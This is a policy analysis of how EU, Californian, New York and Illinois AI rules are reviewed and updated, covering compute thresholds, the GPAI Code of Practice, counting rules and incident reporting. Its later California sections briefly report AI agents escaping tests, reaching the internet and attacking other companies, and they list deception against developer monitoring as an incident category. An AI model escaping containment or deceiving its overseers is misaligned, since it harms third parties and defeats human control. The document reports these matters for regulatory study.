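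Some groups can contribute later than others. The GDPR report drew on a standing group of companies, civil society organisations and other stakeholders, and a summary of the group's views is dated June 2024, a month before the report was published. The Commission noted that responses to its public call for evidence "largely echoed" those views. A submission that repeats what established stakeholders have already said is unlikely to change much, although the Commission did not dismiss the public responses.

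### What the GDPR's scheduled reports achieved

The GDPR is a fairly close precedent, because it is also a complex digital law that the Commission must evaluate every four years. It began to apply on 25 May 2018 (Wahl 2020, *Commission Evaluation Report on GDPR*), and the Commission's reports were due on 25 May 2020 and 25 May 2024. The first was one month late and the second two months late, much shorter delays than the nine months for the first yearly review under the AI Act.

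According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes 2 year report on implementation of the GDPR*, the Commission's first report went beyond the two topics the law specifically required it to examine, data transfers abroad and cooperation between authorities. The report proposed no revision of the law. In the European Commission's *Two years of the GDPR* (2020), a set of questions and answers, officials said it was "premature" to draw definite conclusions and expected more experience to help with most of the problems.

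One finding from the 2020 review did help lead to a proposal. The Commission had noted that differences between national procedures made cross-border cases slow and inconsistent, and in July 2023 it proposed a regulation to harmonise those procedures. It also drew on a list of problems that the data protection authorities had sent it in October 2022 and on a call for evidence in February 2023. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the regulation when the second report appeared.

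By the second report, the Commission had far more evidence, including more than 6,680 fines totalling about €4.2 billion and over 20,000 investigations that authorities had opened on their own initiative. It still focused on applying the existing law better. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?* highlights the Commission's calls for clearer guidance, more support for compliance and more consistent enforcement. Even guidance came slowly. The Commission had asked the authorities' joint board for guidelines on scientific research in 2020, and stakeholders were still asking for them in 2024.

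Changes to the AI Office's powers or a possible EU agency may have better prospects in 2028 and 2029 than a new area for the high-risk list. They resemble the one proposal that followed from the 2020 report on the GDPR, which concerned how authorities work together, a problem they knew at first hand and had documented in detail. However, two reports on one law are a small sample, and AI is changing faster than data protection did. Political pressure can also speed up changes, as the ban on sexual deepfakes showed.

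The Commission considered two years of experience too little to justify revising the GDPR. The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses will have applied for two years in December 2029, and those for regulated products in August 2030. If the Commission applies the same standard, it will consider both 2028 and 2029 too early to revise the high-risk rules. The first scheduled report based on enough experience would be the enforcement assessment of 2031, and the next general evaluation is not due until 2033.

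## Updates to the EU Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) can change well before 2028, because changing them requires neither a delegated act nor a vote in Parliament. The code describes how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act, and the guidelines explain which models and developers have those duties.

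The Commission consulted the public on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025, showed a version to the member states on 30 June and approved the text on 18 July, less than three months after the consultation opened. A delegated act under the AI Act normally takes at least four months, mostly because of the objection period, which guidelines do not have.

### How the Code can change

Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's page on the Code, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

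Article 56(8) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of the Code "as appropriate". The article sets no interval, but in its *General FAQ* on the Code, the European Commission commits the AI Office to a review at least every two years. Counting from the Code's publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The Office can start an update earlier if technology or the risks change, or if experience with the rules shows a need. It may propose a streamlined process for this, but the FAQ sets out no steps or deadlines.

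The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter asked for a review about every two years, with input from independent experts, and for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. Their statement is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office about reviews.

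The Commission's FAQ adopts the two-year interval but does not provide for immediate updates. The AI Office will send any new text to the signatories and invite them to sign it. A company could therefore refuse a stricter measure, and it can withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office and the European AI Board would presumably also have to find the new version adequate, as they did with the original.

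### Where the safety chapter depends on the science

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory of its safety chapter to assess four risks, and adding a fifth would require a new text. The four are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks carried out with a model's help; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

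Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and under Measure 2.1 they must consider relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. A published warning from the panel could therefore alert every signatory to a new risk long before a formal review. Each company would still judge whether the risk was systemic for its own model.

The Code's standard for evaluations can rise without a change to its text. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. Suppose a university team shows that a common test of hacking skill greatly underestimates models' abilities because evaluators give the models too little time and too few tools. Signatories must use techniques that minimise such underestimates and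 draw out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could. A company would therefore struggle to defend continued use of the old test, especially since the AI Office can ask it to justify its choice of methods.

Researchers often disagree about which method is at the forefront, and the Code does not appoint anyone to decide, which weakens this standard. A new method is more likely to meet the standard if other groups have reproduced its results, because the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test setting.

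Other parts of the chapter contain fixed figures that could go out of date. Signatories must protect their models against outside attackers who are not working for a state. The glossary describes such an attack as comparable to the work of about ten experienced professionals over several months with a budget of up to €1 million. If AI tools let a much smaller group carry out an equally capable attack, this description would be too narrow. Measurements of how much AI reduces the cost of an attack would be good evidence for the first review.

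### New interpretations of the same text

On 9 September 2026, the Commission's page still offered the July 2025 text of the Code and mentioned no revision. The AI Office has been working on how companies should interpret the Code. A recital requires signatories to read the safety chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so new guidance can affect them without their signing again.

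Much of this work takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the group's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said analysis of how people use a model can form part of the monitoring required after release and inform the assessment of systemic risk. The Office also said that companies may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, and that they must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Such clauses typically let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model.

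Research can also contribute to these interpretations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries to produce implementation priorities and a detailed checklist. The checklist doesn't change the Code's wording, but a company that ignores it will probably have to explain more about how it allocates responsibility.

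### The 10^23 figure for general-purpose models

Under the guidelines' indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 fails this test. The Commission chose the compute threshold itself, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't contain one. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP would not be general-purpose if transcription was all it could do well, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify in exceptional cases.

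The Commission based the figure on the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. It estimated that training eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP each. The figure corresponds only loosely to a billion parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below it, while one with 600 million exceeded it because its developer had trained it on far more text.

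The Commission proposed a lower figure in the consultation, then raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover. The guidelines show that the figure depended on a short list of examples, which an outside researcher could easily check or extend. They do not attribute the change to any particular submission.

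The choice of abilities can also be revised. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act leaves open whether a model is general if it can do a wide range of tasks within only one field, such as protein design. The Commission could address this in new guidelines.

### What counts as training compute

Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. This includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If the synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate all of it, including material it later discarded.

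Providers need not count the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments or the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. They can also leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, which makes it easier for a capable distilled model to stay below the threshold. The Commission notes that these exclusions may change as technology evolves.

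Such rules can decide whether a model crosses the threshold, as an invented example shows. A developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Some of the training text came from a parent model with 1 trillion parameters, which generated 1 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept only the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 1 trillion took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the parent on 10 trillion tokens had taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

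| Counting rule | Sum, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated text counts (the present rule for non-public data) | 8.4 + 2.0 | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Only the text kept for training counts | 8.4 + 0.2 | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| No generated text counts (the present rule for public data) | 8.4 | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| All generated text and the parent's training count | 8.4 + 2.0 + 60 | 7.04 × 10^25 | Yes |

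The model is identical in every row, but the law presumes systemic risk in only two of them. The third row also suggests a loophole. Read literally, the guidelines would let the developer exclude the compute used to generate its synthetic data by publishing that data. The Commission justifies the exclusion by saying that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public material, but a developer can recognise data it generated itself.

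The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP for this model would fall just within that margin, and the provider would not have to notify the Commission.

Recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in a model's cumulative training compute, so guidelines that excluded all synthetic data generation would be hard for the Commission to defend. Counting all the compute used to train the parent model would be too broad, because almost any small model distilled from a frontier model would cross the threshold, however weak it was. Counting part of the parent's compute would be more reasonable, but officials would need experiments comparing distilled models with similar models trained from scratch to choose the fraction.

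The guidelines also affect models already above 10^25 FLOP. If a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission considers actual or forecast benchmark results and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because the provider must keep managing the underlying risk. Since models are judged against the most advanced ones, providers should find it easier to get a new model just above the threshold exempted as the leading models improve, even if the threshold never changes.

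### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies build on a model that someone else has trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. A company whose modification uses more than that becomes a provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final text with the consultation draft, reports that the final version clarifies that this rule does not apply to the original developer.

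For Llama 3.1 405B, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modification would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that modifies a general-purpose model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties for the modified model.

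The Commission set the indicative limit relative to the original model's training compute because adding the same amount of training data takes more compute in a larger model. This is fair to developers of different sizes, but the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is a poor measure of that. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B with 1% of its original training compute, a typical share, would use about 1/33 of the compute needed to reach the limit, even if the fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards or made the model much better at hacking.

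The Commission could still treat the company as a provider in such a case, because the figure is only indicative. Companies may not expect this, since the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says a company becomes a provider "specifically when" a modification exceeds one third. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit and that its approach may change. Researchers could supply useful evidence on a fairly small budget by testing freely downloadable models before and after small modifications and recording the compute used for each modification.

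### Do texts that bind no court matter?

One objection to making changes this way is that Parliament and the Council cannot veto guidelines, even when a counting rule affects companies as much as a change to the threshold would. The guidelines also have no review date. The Commission will review them when "necessary", and it encourages researchers to respond to future consultations but does not promise to hold any. The Signatory Taskforce is a more serious problem, because it lets companies discuss their own duties with the regulator while outsiders have to wait for a report. The report on the July meeting appeared 17 days later.

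The other part of the objection is that the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, so a company that the Commission fined could argue there that the guidelines were wrong. A single judgment could then undo the effect of a finding that officials had accepted.

The main reply is that companies have strong reasons to follow these texts anyway. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company has signed the Code, the Commission focuses on whether it keeps its commitments and may take this into account when setting a fine. Companies that have not signed must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the Code, and may face more requests for information.

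Behaviour so far mostly supports this reply. Just before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety work matched the Code. According to Mondaq, the AI Office's first formal requests, in late August, covered independent evaluations and monitoring after release, which are both in the Code. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, treats the requests as a guide to what the Office expects.

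The evidence that the Code changes companies' behavior is weaker. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes Anthropic's decision to give only vetted partners access to its Mythos model as the kind of measure the Code recommends. But Anthropic said it restricted access because of the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime, so it might well have done the same without the Code.

The reply is convincing about practical effect, but it strengthens the complaint about scrutiny, because a text deserves more public examination if companies follow it. The Commission could answer much of that complaint by publishing drafts of important interpretations for a few weeks of comment, which would still take less time than a delegated act. The legal risk is fairly low for the one-third rule, where the Act leaves a gap, and higher for any counting rule that conflicts with a recital.

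The Code may also become harder to update. The Commission can give it general validity throughout the EU by an implementing act, and later changes would then probably need another such act. The Commission regards the Code as a temporary measure until European standards for general-purpose models are ready. A company that follows those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover, whereas following the Code does not give it that presumption. Researchers who want to influence testing methods in the long term will therefore also need to follow the work of the standards bodies.

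## California's yearly review of who is a frontier developer

California's yearly review of SB 53 produces recommendations that bind no one unless legislators act on them. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which SB 53 added in 2025, requires the Department of Technology to assess "recent evidence and developments" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions that together determine who has duties under the law.

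### Three definitions that build on one another

The California Department of Technology reproduces the definitions on the web page where it collected comments. The duties in the last column come from *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the bill.

| Term | Current definition | What the definition should cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
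| Frontier model | A foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Models at the frontier of AI development | None for the model itself |
| Frontier developer | A person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, using that much compute itself | Developers who are themselves at the frontier | A short transparency report for each release, and incident reports within 15 days |
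| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates | Well-resourced frontier developers | In addition, a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and confidential reports on internal use |

The definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that fine-tune another company's frontier model without using enough computing power themselves. If a start-up downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24 more, the result is probably a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. The start-up is not a frontier developer, because it used only 10^24 operations itself. If it had used 8 × 10^25, it would have passed the EU's one-third limit for modified models and become a provider there, but it would still have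 no duties in California.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028, regardless of when it trained its models.

California's text is clearer than the EU's "state of the art" wording about which way the compute threshold should move. A threshold that covers only frontier models has to rise as the largest training runs grow. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as an answer to "scope creep", in which more and more developers cross a fixed threshold. The committee's analysis also notes that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold.

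The Legislature seems to have left efficient but dangerous models for later. Its findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If the Department recommended a lower threshold, it would have to explain how a model well behind the leading ones still counts as being at the frontier.

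### Five criteria and the studies that would bear on them

The Department must consider five criteria, and the section gives them no weights. One is whether similar thresholds appear in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations. Only this criterion can determine the outcome, because if a federal law or regulation defines the same thing, the Department "shall align" with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

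So far, the review has few federal definitions to align with. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, cites "inaction by Congress" as a reason for the state to act. President Trump issued an order in December 2025 that discourages state regulation of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Discouraging state regulation would not by itself trigger the duty to align, which concerns only definitions.

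A useful study would apply several existing definitions to the same list of models and record where the results differ. The EU and California thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and their counting rules differ too. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU guidelines usually count. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's rule but 9 × 10^25 on a literal reading of California's definition, just below the state's threshold.

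The Department must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and governments. Any study can reach the Department this way, but the people who respond to an open call for comments rarely represent everyone a rule affects. A survey of developers who expect to approach 10^26 operations within two years, including open-source groups, would show what they know about the law and how much it would cost them to comply.

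The next criterion is whether developers can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them. The current definitions meet this criterion fairly well, because a company knows how much compute it intends to use and, by January, what it earned last year. The main uncertainty is how much compute it will add after the original run. A developer that plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 30% through reinforcement learning ends up at 1.04 × 10^26, just above the 10^26 threshold. Researchers could compare planned and final compute for past models to calculate how often such additions would have pushed a model over the threshold. If the Department considered a definition based on capabilities, studies that predict a model's test results from smaller training runs would also matter, because developers can't test a model before they train it.

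The simplicity of the law's definitions is easy to measure. A team could describe twenty invented companies to a group of lawyers and engineers, ask which ones the law covers, and record how often their answers agree. The revenue threshold may cause more disagreement than the compute threshold, because the $500 million includes affiliates' revenue, and experts may differ on whether a company that owns part of an AI developer counts as an affiliate.

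The last criterion is whether people outside the company can verify that the law covers it. Researchers could test this by asking outsiders to estimate, from other public information, the training compute of models whose developers have disclosed it, and then comparing the estimates with the disclosed figures. If the estimates were usually within a factor of two, outsiders could be fairly confident about any model they put above 2 × 10^26 or below 5 × 10^25, but not about models in between. If the error were a factor of five, the uncertain range would run from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, which could include many of the models that matter. Private companies may not publish their revenue.

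Outside auditors may eventually help with this. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws from September 2026. One creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of auditors. Newsom's order requires the state to post its application rules for auditing organisations by 1 May 2027, so the auditors will come too late for the first report.

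The five criteria favour a compute threshold. Three of them (advance knowledge, simplicity and outside verification) are among the reasons Heim and Koessler give for using compute, and none of the five directly concerns how dangerous a model is. Risk counts only under the general instruction to consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes. According to the committee's analysis, the Department could recommend definitions based on capabilities, but those three criteria would count against them. A researcher who wants such a definition would therefore need to show that compute is a poor measure of danger and that capability tests are predictable, simple and repeatable by outsiders.

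### How the power to update the law shrank

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, already had the deadline of 1 January 2027, with yearly updates after that. SB 53 kept this schedule but changed the legal effect of the update.

| Version | Who would act each year | Result | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | A regulation updating which models the law covers | A new Board of Frontier Models |
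| SB 53 in July 2025 | Attorney General | A regulation updating which developers the law covers | No vote by the Legislature |
| SB 53 as signed | Department of Technology | A report with recommendations | Both houses of the Legislature and the governor, for any change |

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to write a report on frontier AI policy. In their March 2025 draft, quoted in BCLP's *From veto to victory*, they called for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". The Institute for Law & AI agreed in its comments on the draft (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). In the final report in June, the experts also recommended a way to replace the metrics altogether if necessary.

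The July version of SB 53 followed this advice closely. The threshold of 10^26 would have applied until the Attorney General adopted a new definition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that month. The Attorney General would have had to weigh almost the same five criteria as the Department does now, although the summary of that version includes no duty to align with federal definitions.

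The Attorney General could not, however, extend the definition to developers with fewer resources or to those significantly behind the frontier. If such developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal, and only new legislation could bring them in. The final law removed the Attorney General's power over the definition, and section 22757.14 contains no equivalent duty to warn the Legislature about developers the definition leaves out.

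Amendments of 5 September 2025, six days before the committee's hearing, removed the rule-making power. They were meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September analysis; the Future of Privacy Forum's account left the motive open. The amendments also dropped independent audits planned from 2030, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. The analysis does not attribute the loss of rule-making power to any one of these groups.

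BCLP writes that the yearly review "ensures the regulation stays current". The law ensures only that the Legislature receives a report.

### Should the Legislature keep the decision?

The best argument for keeping the decision with elected legislators is that moving the threshold changes which companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and legislators have to answer to voters for that choice. Legislators can also change the duties at the same time, for example by making the rules stricter and applying them to fewer companies, which an agency with power over only the definition could not do.

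An outdated compute threshold also does less harm in California than in the EU, at least under the current law, because a revenue test keeps the demanding rules for a small group of developers even if the threshold never moves. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. That is close to a doubling every year and implies about 106 models at the start of 2029, which is above Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but well within their range. However, many of these models will belong to the same few companies, and developers below $500 million in revenue have only light duties. Their transparency reports need to cover little more than a contact point, a release date, and a model's languages, formats, intended uses and restrictions.

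The main argument on the other side is delay. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed it. If the Department reports on 1 January 2027 and a bill follows the same calendar, a new definition would apply from 1 January 2028. Anyone who sent evidence to the Department just before the June 2026 deadline would have waited 19 months. At the four- to five-fold yearly growth that Erben and colleagues report, the largest training runs would grow 9- to 13-fold in that time. A threshold chosen to match the frontier in mid-2026 would therefore be about a tenth of the frontier level when it took effect.

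A bill also gives the groups that objected to rule-making by the Attorney General a chance every year to object to a new definition. The Legislature does not have to vote on the Department's advice, hold a hearing or explain why it did nothing. A busy legislature can postpone a technical correction to a number without much public criticism.

The July draft excluded smaller developers and those behind the frontier. This largely dealt with a common and generally serious concern about agency rule-making, which is that a regulator will gradually extend a law to companies legislators never had in mind. The final amendments therefore added fairly little democratic control, while making the process much slower.

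Dividing the work between the Legislature and an agency would probably be better than either version. The Legislature could keep control of the metric, the revenue test and the duties, and set a range for the compute threshold, such as 10^26 to 10^27. An agency could choose a number within that range by regulation each year. Companies would know the limits in advance, and legislators would have to vote only when the range was wrong. This would not solve the problem of dangerous models trained with compute far below the range.

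### The first cycle

In May 2026 the Department said on its web page that it would review only comments submitted through its online form before 1 June. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organisation. The form had a part for each of the three definitions and space for other comments, and the Department offered information sessions on how to use it.

The Department reserved the right to publish every response under the sender's name, and it told respondents not to include confidential information. These rules make the process more open but limit the evidence it can gather. A company could not use the form to explain in confidence how much compute its next model would need, and a researcher who sent results that a journal had not yet released would risk the Department publishing them.

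The deadline for comments fell seven months before the report was due. Between July and September, companies released new models, and the public learned of several incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and attacked other companies. Research on these events came too late to be submitted as comments.

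The 1 June deadline applied only to evidence submitted through the form. The law requires the Department to assess "recent evidence", and nothing in section 22757.14 prevents its staff from reading about a new model in October. After 1 June, though, researchers depended on officials finding their work.

Missing the deadline probably mattered less for the agent incidents than it seems. The Department's recommendations cover only the three definitions of who is in scope, and Newsom's order describes the recent incidents as coming from large frontier developers, who already have the most demanding duties. The incidents mainly exposed a weakness in the definition that determines what companies must report, which the yearly review does not cover. New models are more relevant to the review because they show where the frontier is.

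On 7 August, California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed thirteen yearly due dates from 2027 to 2039 and no report yet. As of early December, the Department does not appear to have published its recommendations or the submissions. The report is not late, but outsiders cannot yet tell how many people responded or whether any sent original research.

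### A faster route in the autumn

Separately from the yearly review, Newsom's September order directed the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November, less than two months later. The topics included independent verification, a way to shut down frontier models in an emergency, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. They did not include the three definitions covered by the yearly review, although the agency could add topics.

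Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on them, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

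As with the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, a series of alarming events led a government to act sooner than its scheduled review would have. This weakens the claim that the Legislature's role makes change slow, since this panel's recommendations need a bill just as the Department's do. But the government moved quickly because the public was alarmed, and a report on whether 10^26 is still the right threshold is unlikely to cause that kind of alarm.

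The Department's review may now coincide with new legislation. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the Department's report is due on 1 January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Any bill on these subjects will have to specify which companies it covers, and the existing definitions are the obvious starting point. The $500 million threshold, and the Department's advice on where to set it, would matter much more if the state could shut down a large frontier developer's model than they do under a transparency law.

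Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in Congress, so another legislator will have to turn any recommendation from the Department into a bill.

### New yearly data on incidents and whistleblowers

From 1 January 2027, two other state bodies must send the Legislature and the governor yearly reports with anonymised and aggregated information. The Office of Emergency Services reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on the whistleblower reports that office has reviewed. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts the underlying reports from public records requests, so these summaries may be all that outsiders see.

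Both reports start on the same date as the Department's recommendations, so the Department cannot use their published figures in the first cycle. It could use them in its second report, due in January 2028.

The incident figures may be very small at first. A critical safety incident must fall into one of four categories:

- access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters) without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury
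- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

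The July version of the bill would also have counted as incidents the theft of model weights when nobody was hurt and loss of control that damaged only property. Under the final text, an agent that escapes a test and hacks another company would often not count, unless the developer concluded that the deception category applied. CalMatters reports that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold for what counts for this reason. A report with no incidents would show very little about how safe the models are.

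Reporting also started slowly. In February 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system, although its website told companies whom to contact. By May, the Department of Technology was directing reports to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

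Researchers can add to this data, which they cannot do through the EU's reporting tools. Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident in California by giving the date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. The Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outside report is therefore more likely to be reviewed if it addresses the legal categories directly and includes evidence that officials can check.

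The whistleblower figures will also have gaps. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the September amendments removed contractors from this protection. The November recommendations would bring contractors back and add former employees. Employees may also raise concerns inside the company or with a federal authority, which the Attorney General's report would not include. A rise in the figures could mean that companies have become more dangerous, or only that more employees have learned about the law.

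If the Legislature widens the definition of an incident in 2027, the counts before and after the change will not be comparable. Suppose the first report lists three incidents and a later one lists forty, of which four would have met the old definition. Under the old definition, the count rose only from three to four. Researchers could work this out only if the Office published separate figures for each category, and they would have the best chance of getting those figures if they asked before the Office settled on a format.

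Incident figures broken down by developer size would be the most useful for the Department's review. If smaller frontier developers had as many incidents as large ones, the case for lowering the revenue test would be much stronger. But each group has so few companies that even a simple breakdown might reveal which one had an incident, and the law bars the Office from publishing information that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity.

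The documents that companies must publish under their own names may therefore be more useful than either yearly report. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a model for transparency rules that generate evidence. Large frontier developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A researcher could collect every version, record when a company weakened or strengthened a safeguard and what reason it gave, and send the results to the Department without waiting for the state to release any data.

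## Rule-making, reports and audits in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California, but neither state requires a yearly study of whether those thresholds are still right. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It was the first to require independent audits.

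### What New York's office can change by rule

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, will administer the RAISE Act. The enacted text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows DIGIT to adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed". California's Department of Technology has no comparable power under SB 53.

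DIGIT cannot change the thresholds, because the Act sets them and a regulation cannot override the statute it implements. But DIGIT could probably clarify how developers count their compute. New York's definition, like California's, does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If DIGIT ruled that this compute counts, the Act could cover a developer that had been just below the threshold. The developer could argue in court that the rule went beyond the definition.

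The power over reporting is probably more important. DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples cover information gathered after a critical safety incident and sending companies' safety frameworks to the office.

New York has the same four categories of critical safety incident as California, so an AI agent that escapes a test and hacks another company would often not count there either. DIGIT cannot change the categories, but it could plausibly require companies to report such escapes separately. Good evidence that escapes tend to precede more serious incidents could therefore help create a binding duty without new legislation.

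The wording leaves some doubt about how far this power goes. A company might argue that DIGIT may "consider" new requirements but not impose them, though this argument is fairly weak because the sentence is in a section headed "Rulemaking authority". The Act's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers, so they would not apply to smaller developers that broke a new reporting rule.

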